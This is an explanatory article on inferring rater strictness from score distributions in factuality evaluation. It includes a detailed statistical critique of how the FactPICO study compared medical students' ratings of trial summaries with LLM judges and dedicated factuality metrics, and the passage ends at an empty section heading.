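# Rater strictness and skewed score distributions in factuality evaluation by language models and people

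## What a distribution of ratings can and cannot show about a rater

Factuality evaluation is the practice of scoring how accurate a text is. Sometimes evaluators check the text against facts about the world, such as whether a trial enrolled 400 people. More often, in work on language models, they check it against a document. For example, an evaluator reads a summary alongside its source article and judges whether the article supports everything the summary says, a property researchers call factual consistency. Language models now write far more text than people could check by hand, so researchers also use software for much of the checking.

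Three kinds of evaluator rate factuality. People are the oldest kind. Experts rate technical texts, and paid crowd workers often rate the rest. An LLM judge is a general language model, such as GPT-4, that receives the text and some instructions and replies with a rating. A dedicated factuality model, such as AlignScore or MiniCheck, is built only to score whether a source supports a text.

The scales vary as well. The simplest has two answers, yes and no. People and LLM judges often use a short numbered scale, 1 to 4 or 1 to 5, with a description for each number. *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of plain-language summaries of medical trials, asked raters to give a 4 when a summary described a key element of the trial accurately, a 3 when it was vague or somewhat inaccurate, a 2 when it was severely inaccurate and a 1 when the element was missing. Dedicated models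 mostly return a decimal between 0 and 1, which a user can keep or convert to a yes or no by setting a threshold.

One evaluator may give nine texts in ten the top rating, another may use the whole scale, and a third may rarely go above the bottom of it. The first may be lenient and the third strict, but that conclusion depends on an easily missed assumption about how accurate the texts are.

### Mean, spread and skewness

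Suppose a rater gives the scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ to n texts. The usual summary of the distribution is:

- mean: m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ
- standard deviation: s = √[ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)² ]
- skewness: g = (1/n) Σ [ (xᵢ − m) / s ]³

The mean gives the level of the scores. The standard deviation gives their spread across texts, meaning how much one rater's scores vary from text to text. (How much a score changes when the same rater sees the same text again is a separate matter, and so is the variation between raters.)

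Skewness, g, measures how lopsided a distribution is. Cubing each deviation from the mean keeps its sign and gives large deviations more weight, so a few scores far below the mean can outweigh many slightly above it, making g negative. In a distribution with left, or negative, skew, most scores lie near the top of the scale, with a long tail towards the bottom. With right skew, most scores lie near the bottom and the tail extends towards the top. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero, however wide or narrow it is.

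On a yes-or-no scale, skewness gives no information beyond the mean. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, and let p be the share of yeses. The mean is p and the skewness is (1 − 2p) / √[p(1 − p)], so the mean determines the skewness. A rater who says yes to 90% of texts has a skewness of −2.67, whatever the reason for the yeses.

### Where skew and strictness go together

A rater is strict, or severe, if they tend to give lower scores than a stated reference gives to the same texts, and lenient if they tend to give higher ones. To connect this with skewness, we can assume that each text has a true quality, a number nobody observes directly, and that quality follows a standard normal distribution across texts (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A rater using a 1-to-5 scale then needs four cut-points, the quality values at which the score goes up by one.

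A lenient rater might have cut-points at −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5 standard deviations from the average. This rater gives a 1 only to texts below −2 and a 5 to everything above −0.5. About 69% of a normal distribution lies above −0.5, so about 69% of the texts get a 5 and the rest form a tail to the left. A strict rater with the mirror-image cut-points, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, gives about 69% of the same texts a 1. The table also includes a neutral rater with cut-points at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75.

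| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2.3% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 15.0% | 69.1% | 4.44 | 0.98 | −1.83 |
| Neutral | 22.7% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 17.5% | 22.7% | 3.00 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Strict | 69.1% | 15.0% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 1.56 | 0.98 | +1.83 |

In this example, the folk reading of skew is entirely correct. Lenient raters' scores skew left, strict raters' scores skew right, and the amount of skew increases with the degree of leniency or strictness. This is because all three raters scored the same texts, and the quality of those texts was symmetrically distributed.

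### Where they come apart

If the scale extends low enough, subtracting one point from each of the lenient rater's scores lowers the mean from 4.44 to 3.44. Each score stays the same distance from the mean, so the standard deviation, the skewness and the correlation with any other rater do not change. A rater who gave these new scores would be one point stricter than the original rater on every text. The histogram would still be just as skewed to the left, so someone who judged by skew alone would call the new rater lenient.

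The other failure matters more in practice because it doesn't depend on odd arithmetic. A rating depends only on how far a text lies above or below the cut-points, so raising the quality of every text has the same effect as lowering every cut-point by the same amount. If the neutral rater scores better texts, with an average quality of 1.25 instead of 0, the cut-points at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 sit 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 below the average text. These are the lenient rater's distances, so the neutral rater now produces the same histogram as the lenient rater, with 69% fives, a mean of 4.44 and a skewness of −1.83. More data of the same kind would not distinguish a neutral rater with better texts from a lenient rater with the original ones.

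Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that common rating models assume the quality being rated is normally distributed, while real distributions may be skewed or have several peaks. When quality is skewed, even a rater with perfectly even-handed cut-points will produce somewhat skewed scores.

Measurement Research Associates compared lenient, moderate and severe examiners on a scale that included 3s and 4s. When the candidates were of moderate ability, all three groups gave a similarly high percentage of 3s. The lenient examiners gave the most 4s, but about 65% of their ratings were still 3s. The most common rating therefore depended mostly on the candidates' ability, while the examiners' severity affected how often they gave the less common ratings.

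In workplaces, each rater often rates a different set of people, which makes it harder to tell how strict a rater is. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points* describes a study by Hung and Wang in which five managers rated 238 workers on four occasions, and one manager ranked as the most severe every time. The note's conclusion that this manager's workers were at a disadvantage depends on the assumption that the departments were equally good. The ratings could have looked the same if that manager had the weakest department.

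A second set of scores for the same texts can help separate a rater's strictness from the quality of the texts. If several raters score the same texts, any gap between their averages comes from the raters. This shows who is stricter than whom, but not whether the whole panel is lenient, because more lenient raters and better texts would both raise everyone's scores. Comparison with a trusted reference, such as expert scores, can show that too, as far as the experts deserve the trust. The natural measure is then the offset, which is a judge's mean score minus the human mean score on the same texts and the same scale. *Estimating individual rater reliabilities* (1992) reaches a similar requirement for estimating the reliability of each rater. Several independent raters must observe the same people, though under certain assumptions an external measure can replace one of the raters.

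### The classical rater effects

Psychologists have studied this problem for about a century, mostly in supervisors who rate employees and teachers who mark essays. In 1929 Kneeland described raters who scored well above the midpoint of the scale and seems to have coined the word "lenient" for them. Two years later Ford added the opposite term, "severe". By the 1970s researchers had published many studies but did not agree much on what the terms meant.

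*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) catalogued the definitions used in more than 20 articles from three journals. Some articles defined leniency as a higher rating than the person's behaviour warrants, which presumes that someone knows the true level. Others defined it as a shift of the average away from the midpoint of the scale. Saal and colleagues were rightly sceptical of the second definition. It assumes that the average employee belongs at the midpoint, but employers select and train staff to perform better than that. Jin and Eckes (2022) use a definition closer to the first, in which severity makes average scores lower than the quality of the performances would lead one to expect.

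The catalogue also lists three ways of measuring leniency and severity:

- Compare the mean rating with the midpoint of the scale. This was by far the most popular method.
- Have several raters score the same people, and test with an analysis of variance whether the raters' averages differ by more than chance would produce. Statisticians call such a difference a rater main effect.
- Compute the skewness of the ratings, and take significant negative skewness as leniency and significant positive skewness as severity.

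Researchers have used skewness to measure strictness, but less often than the other two measures. Saal and colleagues give one example, a 1976 study, co-written by Saal, of ratings of police officers.

The three measures can also give conflicting results. The same three psychologists had police sergeants rate their subordinates on an ordinary graphic rating scale and a "mixed standard" scale, then compared the two formats for leniency and severity. The mixed standard scale did better on the means and the rater main effect, but the graphic scale did better on skewness. A researcher who had chosen only one of these measures in advance would have reported a clear result, but the choice of measure would have determined which format came out better.

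Even the two better measures capture different things. If half of a panel rates consistently high and the other half consistently low, the overall mean lands near the midpoint, which suggests no leniency, but the analysis of variance will probably show a large difference between raters. If every rater is equally lenient, the analysis shows no rater main effect. A high mean can also occur without leniency. Saal and colleagues give the examples of a scale with four negative labels and one positive one, where the psychological middle is not the numerical middle, and a group of weight lifters rated for strength.

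Two further effects concern the spread of ratings, and people confuse them. Central tendency is a reluctance to use the extremes of the scale, which makes ratings bunch around the midpoint. Restriction of range is broader and includes bunching around any point, whether high, low or middle. The distinction is useful for factuality scores, since an LLM judge that gives almost every summary a 4 out of 4 restricts the range without showing central tendency.

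A narrow spread is as ambiguous as skew. If the texts really are much alike, a good rater should give them similar scores. Yue (2011), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effect Using Simulation Methods and Rasch Measurement Analysis*, adds that random error inflates the standard deviation of a rater's scores, so a small standard deviation may come from a rater who avoids extreme scores or from an accurate one. In Yue's simulations, where the raters who avoided extremes were known by construction, the standard deviation still identified them rather well, and better than the standard fit statistics that testing companies use. This gives some support for using it to compare raters under similar conditions, but it does not help interpret a single rater's histogram.

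Myford and Wolfe (2003) extended the list in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*. Their two-part paper, completed in 2004, covers leniency and severity, central tendency, randomness, halo (a general impression of a person that colours the ratings of separate qualities) and differential severity, where a rater is harder on some groups or tasks than on others. They estimate a rater's severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which places raters and the things they rate on the same scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that mark essays, applies all of these methods and treats the models as another panel of raters.

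In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score the clock drawing test, in which a patient draws a clock face and a clinician grades it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers picked 597 drawings so that each reference score had about 100. Because the reference scores were evenly spread, any bunching in the models' ratings had to come from the models. All three model families used 0 and 5 too rarely and 1 and 4 too often, so the worst drawings scored slightly too high and the best slightly too low. Such errors can nearly cancel out in the overall mean, so a study that reported only an offset could miss them.

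### Correlation and agreement

Most studies that compare an automatic evaluator with people report a correlation or an agreement score rather than an offset or skewness. Correlation and agreement scores leave out different information, so an evaluator can do very well on one measure and very poorly on another.

Rank correlation asks whether two raters put the texts in the same order. Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank, averages the ranks of tied texts, and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau works through all pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if both raters prefer the same text and discordant if they prefer different ones. The common version, tau-b, is

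tau-b = (C − D) / √[ (N − Tₓ)(N − Tᵧ) ]

where C and D count the concordant and discordant pairs, N is the number of all pairs, and Tₓ and Tᵧ count the pairs that each rater ties.

Exact agreement is the share of texts that two raters label the same way. Two raters who both label nearly every text "accurate" will have high exact agreement even if neither reads the texts. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa adjust for this. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same label frequencies but labelled independently of the other.

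Three invented pairs of raters show how the measures behave. In the first two pairs, the reference rater gives each score from 1 to 5 to a fifth of the texts. The first comparison rater scores every text one point lower than the reference does, on a scale that runs down to 0. The second gives the same scores as the reference, except that it gives a 2 instead of a 1 and a 4 instead of a 5. The last row compares the strict and lenient raters from the cut-point example.

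| Comparison | Offset | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau-b | Exact agreement | Within one point | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point lower throughout | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% | −0.19 |
| Ends pulled in | 0 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 60% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Strict against lenient cut-points | −2.89 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 5% | 13% | −0.01 |

If one rater's scores are consistently higher or lower than another's by the same amount, their rank correlation is still 1, but they never agree exactly. If one rater instead scores extreme items closer to the middle, the rank correlation can stay almost as high and the average difference can be zero, even when the spread of scores is more than a third smaller.

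In the last row, the two raters never disagree about which of two texts is better, but ties reduce their rank correlation (rho) to only 0.43. The lenient rater gives a 5 to everything in the upper 69% and can only tell bad texts apart, while the strict rater gives a 1 to everything in the lower 69% and can only tell good texts apart. Rank correlation ignores a *constant* difference in strictness, but it falls when strictness pushes scores against the end of the scale and creates ties. A reader may then mistake a difference in strictness for bad judgement.

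With longer or finer scales, ties matter less, and the order of scores can stay much the same even when raters differ greatly. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer a ten-item hate speech questionnaire about some 6,000 social media comments. Scores derived from the models' answers alone ranked the comments in almost the same order as the human-derived scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916, even though the models differed systematically from people in severity. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, a guide for users of rating software, recommends a correlation-based index where raters must agree on which performances are higher and which are lower. The order may be enough for a team that wants to know whether system A writes more accurate summaries than system B, but a team that plans to discard every summary below 3 also needs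 the level of the scores to be right.

Kappa can also mislead when one label dominates, as "accurate" often does. Suppose people give 90% of summaries a 4 on a 1-to-4 scale, and a judge gives every summary a 4. Exact agreement is 90%, but Cohen's kappa is 0 because a judge that always gives a 4 would agree with people that often by chance. The rank correlation is undefined because the judge's scores don't vary. Randolph's kappa, the version that Joseph and colleagues report for their two human evaluators, is 0.87. It sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here 25%, however often the raters use each label. All of these results are correct, but a reader who saw only exact agreement and Randolph's kappa could miss that the judge gives every summary the same score.

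High agreement among automatic raters also does not guarantee that the answer options work as a scale. On the questionnaire item about violence, Sachdeva and Boudol found a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.758 among the language models. But when they estimated how much hatefulness it took to move a model from each answer option to the next, the amounts followed no consistent order.

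The first two rows of the table suggest that agreement within one point is the most lenient measure. In the clock drawing study, GPT-5 scored within one point of the reference 92% of the time. A conventional image model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the task did so 91% of the time, although GPT-5's average error was larger (0.67 points against 0.52). A newer model, GPT-5.4, was within one point 89% of the time. The researchers also applied a screening rule that treats any score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment. Under this rule, GPT-5 cleared 81% of the drawings that the reference scores counted as healthy, while GPT-5.4 cleared 45%.

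## The FactPICO study of medical summaries

In 2024, Joseph and colleagues brought to factuality evaluation an inference that the older rating literature treated with suspicion, judging how strict raters are from the skew of their scores. They had two medical students rate several hundred summaries of clinical trials, ran nine automatic evaluators on the same summaries, and compared the score distributions. They suggested that people seemed less strict than many of the automatic evaluators. The study includes enough other data to check that suggestion, at least for the evaluators that used roughly the same scale as the students.

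### How the students rated the summaries

The source texts were 115 abstracts of randomised controlled trials, drawn at random from a larger set of published trials. Joseph and colleagues excluded abstracts that already had a plain-language summary written by a person, because the language models might have seen that summary in training. Three models from 2023, GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama-2-Chat and Alpaca, each summarised every abstract, producing 345 summaries in total. The prompts imitated ordinary use. GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat got a request from the parent of a fifth grader who wanted to know what the passage meant, and Alpaca was told to make the passage easier for non-native speakers of English.

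The raters were two fifth-year medical students. They rated how well each summary described the trial's four PICO elements: population (who took part), intervention (the treatment), comparator (what the treatment was compared with, often a placebo) and outcome (what the researchers measured). They also rated how accurately the summary conveyed particular results from the abstract. All five ratings used the 1-to-4 scale on which 1 means the element is missing, and the students wrote a short reason for each rating.

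A poster by Joseph and colleagues shows how a student rated one summary of a nicotine vaccine trial. The trial enrolled smokers, but the summary called them only "people", so the student marked the population as lacking a critical descriptor, which scores 2 on the numerical scale. The summary described the intervention and the outcomes correctly (4 each), left out the placebo (1) and reported the main result somewhat vaguely (3), for an average of 2.8. It loses most of its marks for omissions and contains almost nothing false, so a model that only checks whether the source supports each statement would probably deduct little.

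Both students rated 75 of the 345 summaries, and agreement on the first 30 was low. The researchers rewrote the instructions, asked the students to rate those 30 again and gave them 30 more. Agreement improved, but the two still differed considerably on population and outcome. The researchers then had them discuss the summaries they disagreed on most, reach a consensus, and revise their earlier ratings separately. Finally, both students rated 15 new summaries without discussion.

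| Element | Randolph's kappa, all 75 summaries | Randolph's kappa, last 15 summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 0.59 | 0.80 | +0.21 |
| Comparator | 0.63 | 0.73 | +0.10 |
| Population | 0.47 | 0.56 | +0.09 |
| Outcome | 0.56 | 0.60 | +0.04 |

The students never discussed the reported results, for which kappa was 0.47 across all 75 summaries. Joseph and colleagues take the higher figures for the last 15 summaries as evidence that discussion worked. Discussion probably did help with the intervention. But with 15 summaries and four labels, a single changed rating moves Randolph's kappa by about 0.09, so one changed rating would account for the rise for population, and the rise for outcome is even smaller.

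Discussion of this kind brings two raters into closer agreement, but it can't show whether the standard they settle on is strict or lenient. Some of the rules the students adopted clearly affected that standard. Under one new rule, they recorded separately whether a summary mentioned every outcome measure, so leaving out a minor one no longer had to lower the score. In the written reasons, one student showed similar tolerance, accepting an intervention as accurately described although the summary had left out a drug given alongside it, because the omission didn't "seem very important". Another pair of medical students might have distinguished a 3 from a 4 differently.

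The students' average ratings were 3.53 for Alpaca's summaries, 3.33 for GPT-4's and 3.00 for Llama-2's. Alpaca, a small model, came first mostly by copying from the abstracts. Its summaries shared far more wording with them than the other models' did, and a standard readability formula rated its summaries slightly harder to read than the originals. GPT-4 and Llama-2 rewrote the abstracts in language almost three school grades simpler and lost more of the content.

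### What the researchers saw in the distributions

Four of the nine automatic evaluators were dedicated factuality models. AlignScore averages estimates of how well the source supports each sentence, QuestEval and QAFactEval ask and answer questions, and DAE scores grammatical links between words and keeps the lowest score. Four more were LLM judges (GPT-4 and three smaller models, Llama-2, Alpaca and Mistral) with instructions modelled on the students'. The ninth used GPT-4 to extract the PICO elements and results as quotations, then to rate the extracts instead of the full texts.

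In an appendix, Joseph and colleagues plotted a curve for each evaluator's scores and another for the students' averages. GPT-4, Mistral and to some extent Alpaca had narrow curves, which the researchers read as a preference for a single rating. The dedicated models had wider curves. The researchers took skew to show an evaluator's strictness, "with a more leaning skew indicating the evaluators are less strict". They didn't say which direction they meant, though by the usual convention it would be left. On this reading, they wrote, people could be seen as less strict than many of the metrics. They suggested this might be because the automatic evaluators mistook simplified wording, or accurate explanations that a summary added, for factual errors.

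The researchers present all of this tentatively, in a few sentences of an appendix, and put "strict" in quotation marks. They make three claims, about the width of the distributions, strictness and the cause of the strictness, and the evidence for each is different.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution

To measure how closely each evaluator's distribution matched the students', Joseph and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions with densities p and q, it is

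KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln[ p(x) / q(x) ] dx

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If both are Gaussian (bell curves), P with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ and Q with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, the integral works out as

KL(P‖Q) = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²] / (2σ₂²) − ½

When the two curves are equally wide, the divergence is half the square of the difference between their means, measured in standard deviations. The smallest divergence in the study, 0.015, would then correspond to means 0.17 standard deviations apart, and the largest, 0.406, to means 0.90 apart. Two curves with the same mean can also have a divergence of 0.406, if Q is about 2.2 times or about 0.6 times as wide as P.

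The formula squares the difference between the means, so it gives the same result whether an evaluator's scores are higher or lower than the students'. A large KL divergence therefore can't show that an evaluator is strict, because the evaluator could instead be lenient or have more variable scores.

The next table sets the divergences beside the rank correlation between each evaluator's scores and the students' average ratings.

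| Evaluator | KL divergence from the students' distribution | Spearman's rho with the students' averages |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.015 | 0.348 |
| GPT-4 | 0.016 | 0.619 |
| Mistral | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 with extraction | 0.111 | 0.633 |
| Llama-2 | 0.161 | 0.080 |
| Alpaca | 0.192 | 0.115 |
| DAE | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| QAFactEval | 0.283 | 0.406 |
| QuestEval | 0.406 | 0.412 |

How closely an evaluator matches the students' distribution is almost unrelated to how well it correlates with their ratings. The correlation between the nine evaluators' rankings on these two measures is −0.03. Mistral matches the distribution third best but has the worst correlation with the ratings, while QuestEval has the best correlation of any dedicated model despite matching the distribution worst.

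Joseph and colleagues noticed this mismatch themselves. It arises because KL divergence depends only on how often each score occurs, not on which summary received it. Randomly reassigning the students' 345 average scores among the summaries would leave the distribution unchanged, so the KL divergence would be zero, but the rank correlation would be close to zero. Mistral's results look rather like this. Conversely, an evaluator that ranked every summary in the students' order but kept its scores half as far from the mean would have a rank correlation of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.32 or 0.81 under the Gaussian formula, depending on which distribution counts as P.

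The divergences also suggest that not every dedicated model has a much wider distribution than every LLM judge. The researchers list GPT-4 among the narrow distributions, and AlignScore belongs to the wide group, but both have divergences from the students of no more than 0.016. If the curves are Gaussian, neither can be more than about 14% wider or narrower than the students' curve, so one can be at most about 1.3 times as wide as the other. The contrast with LLM judges may be large for QuestEval or QAFactEval.

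Rank correlation is also limited when many ratings tie at the top of the scale, because few differences are left to rank. GPT-4's ratings of single elements correlated with the students' at 0.56 for the comparator and 0.67 for the reported results, but only at 0.25 for the intervention and 0.28 for the outcome. The students rated the intervention and the outcome highest, with averages of 3.54 and 3.58 out of 4, so part of the drop may come from the summaries rather than from GPT-4. Ties at the top can't explain all of the drop, since the population had the lowest average (3.04) and a correlation of only 0.36.

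### Why the plotted curves cannot show skew

Joseph and colleagues describe the plotted curves as Gaussian approximations of standardised distributions. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it has zero skewness even when the data it is fitted to are skewed. The fit keeps only the mean and standard deviation of the scores. For the lenient rater from the cut-point example, whose scores skewed strongly to the left, the fitted Gaussian is a symmetric hump around the mean of 4.44, with 28% of its area above 5, the highest possible score. Readers can see from such curves whether one lies further to the left or is wider than another, but not whether the underlying scores are skewed.

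The standardisation is also a problem. Researchers usually standardise scores by subtracting each evaluator's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every evaluator a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian fitted to such scores would be the same for all nine evaluators and the students, so every KL divergence would be zero. But the divergences range from 0.015 to 0.406, so the procedure must have differed from this, and Joseph and colleagues don't describe how.

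There are two likely explanations. The researchers may have standardised all the scores against a common mean and standard deviation, which would preserve differences in level and width. Or the curves may be kernel density estimates, which place a small Gaussian bump on each score and add the bumps together. Such a curve can be lopsided, so it would show skew. However, if each evaluator's scores had first been standardised in the usual way, all evaluators would have the same mean and standard deviation. The curves would then not show who scores higher, and a narrow peak would mean that an evaluator's scores cluster tightly apart from a few distant ones. Under either explanation, the curves do not show both the skew and the level of each evaluator's scores, as the researchers needed them to.

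Even an accurate plot of the data would have been hard to interpret, because each plotted value for the students and the LLM judges is an average of ratings for the four elements and the reported results. Averaging changes both the spread and the skew of a distribution. If a judge gives a 4 to 80% of elements and a 1 to the rest, the single ratings have a mean of 3.4, a standard deviation of 1.2 and a skewness of −1.5. If the five ratings of a summary are independent, their averages have the same mean, but a standard deviation of only 0.54 and a skewness of −0.67. If any two of the five ratings instead have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the averages is 0.93.

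So two judges whose individual ratings have the same distribution can have averages that spread very differently. The wider spread may come from a halo effect across the five ratings. A narrow spread may come from a judge who rates each element separately, and needn't mean that the judge prefers one rating. The dedicated models give each summary a single score, so the spread of their scores reflects another process.

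### Whether the dedicated models mistook simplification for error

An offset requires a shared scale, but the students' ratings ran from 1 to 4 and QuestEval's scores run from 0 to 1. Any conversion between the two is arbitrary, because nothing makes a QuestEval score of 0.5 equivalent to a rating of 2.5. Stretching QuestEval's average of 0.46 onto the 1-to-4 scale gives 2.4, almost a point below the students' 3.29. Taking the square root of every QuestEval score first would raise the stretched average to about 3.0 and shrink the gap by two thirds, without changing the order of the summaries or the rank correlation. AlignScore, QuestEval, QAFactEval and DAE therefore have no offset from the students, and comparing averages can't test the claim that these metrics are stricter than people.

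The study's scatter plots support a weaker claim. Joseph and colleagues found that QuestEval tended to give low scores to summaries that the students rated highly, while GPT-4 often gave high scores to summaries that the students rated poorly. They called QuestEval "more cautious". That difference is still partly a matter of scale, but their proposed explanation can be tested independently of scale, because an evaluator that mistakes rewording for error should favour the summaries that copy the most.

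| Evaluator | Alpaca's summaries | GPT-4's summaries | Llama-2's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (1 to 4) | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| AlignScore | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| QAFactEval | 3.68 | 1.98 | 1.89 |
| QuestEval | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DAE | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The students' average scores differed by 0.20 points between Alpaca and GPT-4 and by 0.33 points between GPT-4 and Llama-2. For the dedicated models, the larger gap was between Alpaca, which copied, and GPT-4, which reworded. This gap makes up at least 95% of the distance between the best and worst summariser for QAFactEval and QuestEval, and 73% for AlignScore. QAFactEval and QuestEval hardly distinguished GPT-4 from Llama-2, and DAE scored Llama-2 higher than GPT-4.

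This is what the researchers' explanation predicts, but another explanation also fits the table. The students also marked statements that the summaries had added to the abstracts and judged whether they were true. They found 8 false additions in Alpaca's summaries, 53 in GPT-4's and 57 in Llama-2's. Some were harmful, such as advice that a morphine injection could help "granny or grandpa" with arthritis. The average ratings in the table cover only the four elements and the reported results, so they exclude these additions. A dedicated model that scores the whole summary may detect them. If so, it would lower the scores of GPT-4 and Llama-2 sharply and by about the same amount, and it would look too strict only because the students' averages exclude false additions that the students had found.

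The FactPICO averages can't separate these explanations, because there were only three summarisers and the one that copied most also invented least. Experiments that change the wording but not the facts can separate them more directly. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) started from summaries with known errors. A human editor minimally corrected each summary, and GPT-4 produced further versions that paraphrased or simplified the text without changing its meaning. A good evaluator's score should rise after the correction and barely change after the rewording. AlignScore's scores changed too much after harmless edits, and for some evaluators these edits shifted the score more than real corrections did. Adding a random sentence from the source, which corrects nothing, often raised the dedicated models' scores by as much as fixing the error.

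Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, re-evaluated five factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found a bias against heavily paraphrased text, as the FactPICO explanation requires. Together with the experiment on harmless edits, this makes it likely that GPT-4's and Llama-2's summaries unfairly lost some marks for rewording. It is unclear how many, since GPT-4 may have introduced an occasional real error when it reworded the test summaries.

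The other half of the explanation, about accurate additions, is also plausible. One GPT-4 summary explained whiplash as "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard". The abstract did not define the term, so an evaluator that accepts only what the source supports should reject the definition. The students could apply a different standard and accept it because they knew it was true. Later researchers have built metrics that look up such explanations in outside sources.

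### Strictness measured on the shared scale

The LLM judges' scores can be converted to the students' scale, so an offset can at least be calculated for them. The table below shows results averaged across the three summarisers, with 115 summaries from each. The offsets were calculated from the unrounded means.

| Evaluator | Alpaca's summaries | GPT-4's summaries | Llama-2's summaries | Mean | Offset |
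|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.29 | |
| GPT-4 | 3.61 | 3.53 | 3.15 | 3.43 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4 with extraction | 3.28 | 2.89 | 2.61 | 2.93 | −0.36 |
| Mistral | 3.62 | 3.30 | 3.45 | 3.45 | +0.17 |
| Llama-2 | 3.38 | 3.23 | 3.13 | 3.24 | −0.04 |
| Alpaca | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | −2.35 |

GPT-4 was slightly more lenient than the students, by an average of 0.14 points. Chance in the choice of summaries probably doesn't explain this. If we treat the 345 summaries as independent, the gap would fall within the usual margin of error only if the differences between GPT-4's and the students' average scores per summary had a standard deviation of at least about 1.3 points, which is large for averages on a scale three points long. GPT-4's written reasons also fit with greater leniency. In one case, it wrote that a summary left out that the patients were adults,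 but that this didn't seem crucial. The FactPICO guidelines list demographic details among the critical descriptors of a population, so the omission should have counted under the rules the students used.

Mistral's offset is almost the same but has a different cause. Mistral often described the abstract instead of rating the summary. An abstract nearly always names its own population and treatment, so a judge that reads the wrong text will find them even if the summary omits them. Calling Mistral lenient would therefore be misleading, because it would imply that Mistral detected the faults and scored them generously. Mistral also rated Llama-2's summaries above GPT-4's, while the students ranked Llama-2's clearly last.

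The figures for the other two small models depend on how the researchers converted the numbers. The prompts used a reversed scale, on which 1 meant accurate and 4 meant missing, so Joseph and colleagues subtracted the answers from 5. They left Llama-2's answers unreversed because it often gave high numbers to summaries that its explanations described as accurate, contrary to the instructions, and because its ratings correlated slightly better with the students' that way (a Kendall's tau of 0.055, against −0.060 if reversed). Reversing them would have given Llama-2 a mean of 1.76 and an offset of −1.53. Depending on the conversion, Llama-2 was therefore either about as strict as the students or about a point and a half stricter. Both of the correlations used to choose between the conversions are close to zero.

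Llama-2 misapplied the rating scale inconsistently, so no single conversion can correct its ratings. It gave one summary a 4 because the population was "described accurately", and another a 4 because the information was insufficient and only a 5 would mean a detailed description.

Alpaca's mean of 0.93 is below the lowest point of the students' scale, which shows a further problem with the conversion. For the four PICO elements, the prompt included a fifth answer, 5, for "N/A". The students had the same option, for abstracts that weren't really about a randomised trial and had, for example, no comparator. But the conversion subtracts each answer from 5, so "N/A" becomes 0, a rating worse than "missing". A summary with four perfect ratings and one N/A would average 3.2 instead of 4. Joseph and colleagues concluded that Alpaca had failed to follow the instructions. Leaving its answers unreversed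 would not solve the problem, because they would then average 4.07, above the top of the students' scale.

N/A answers could also affect the other judges' scores. If GPT-4 had answered N/A for one element in ten, and those elements would otherwise have scored about 3.3, the conversion alone would lower its mean by about a quarter of a point. The researchers don't report how often the judges answered N/A or whether they removed those answers before averaging.

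The wording of the rating categories also differed slightly between the students and the judges. The students' second-lowest category for a PICO element required *severe* inaccuracies or a missing critical descriptor, while the corresponding category in the prompt required only that the description be inaccurate. A judge that followed the prompt exactly would therefore give lower ratings than the students for the same fault. The difference was reversed for the reported results, where the students' wording was "inaccurate" and the judges' was "critically inaccurate". The offset of 0.14 is small, so differences like these could have created it or hidden a larger one.

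The comparison between GPT-4's two procedures is more reliable, because both used the same model, reversed scale and category labels for the PICO elements. GPT-4 scored 0.14 above the students when it read the full texts and 0.36 below them when it rated extracts, and it was lower for all three summarisers. Joseph and colleagues suspect that the extracts sometimes lacked context that a judge needs, particularly for the population and the reported results. A description spread over several sentences is hard to capture in a quotation, and anything the first step fails to extract will look missing or not applicable in the second. The change of procedure lowered the mean by half a point, about the same as the gap between the students' scores for the best and worst summarisers. Spearman's rho barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.633.

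## Why prompted language models often settle on one rating

In the FactPICO study, GPT-4 and Mistral each gave scores in a narrow range, seemingly clustered around a single rating. Researchers have since found similar clustering in many other LLM judges and have tested some of the possible causes. In most of this work the judges rated something other than factuality, such as the general quality of a chatbot's answer, so the results show how language models use a rating scale rather than how well they check facts.

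### Twelve judges and 5,000 prompts

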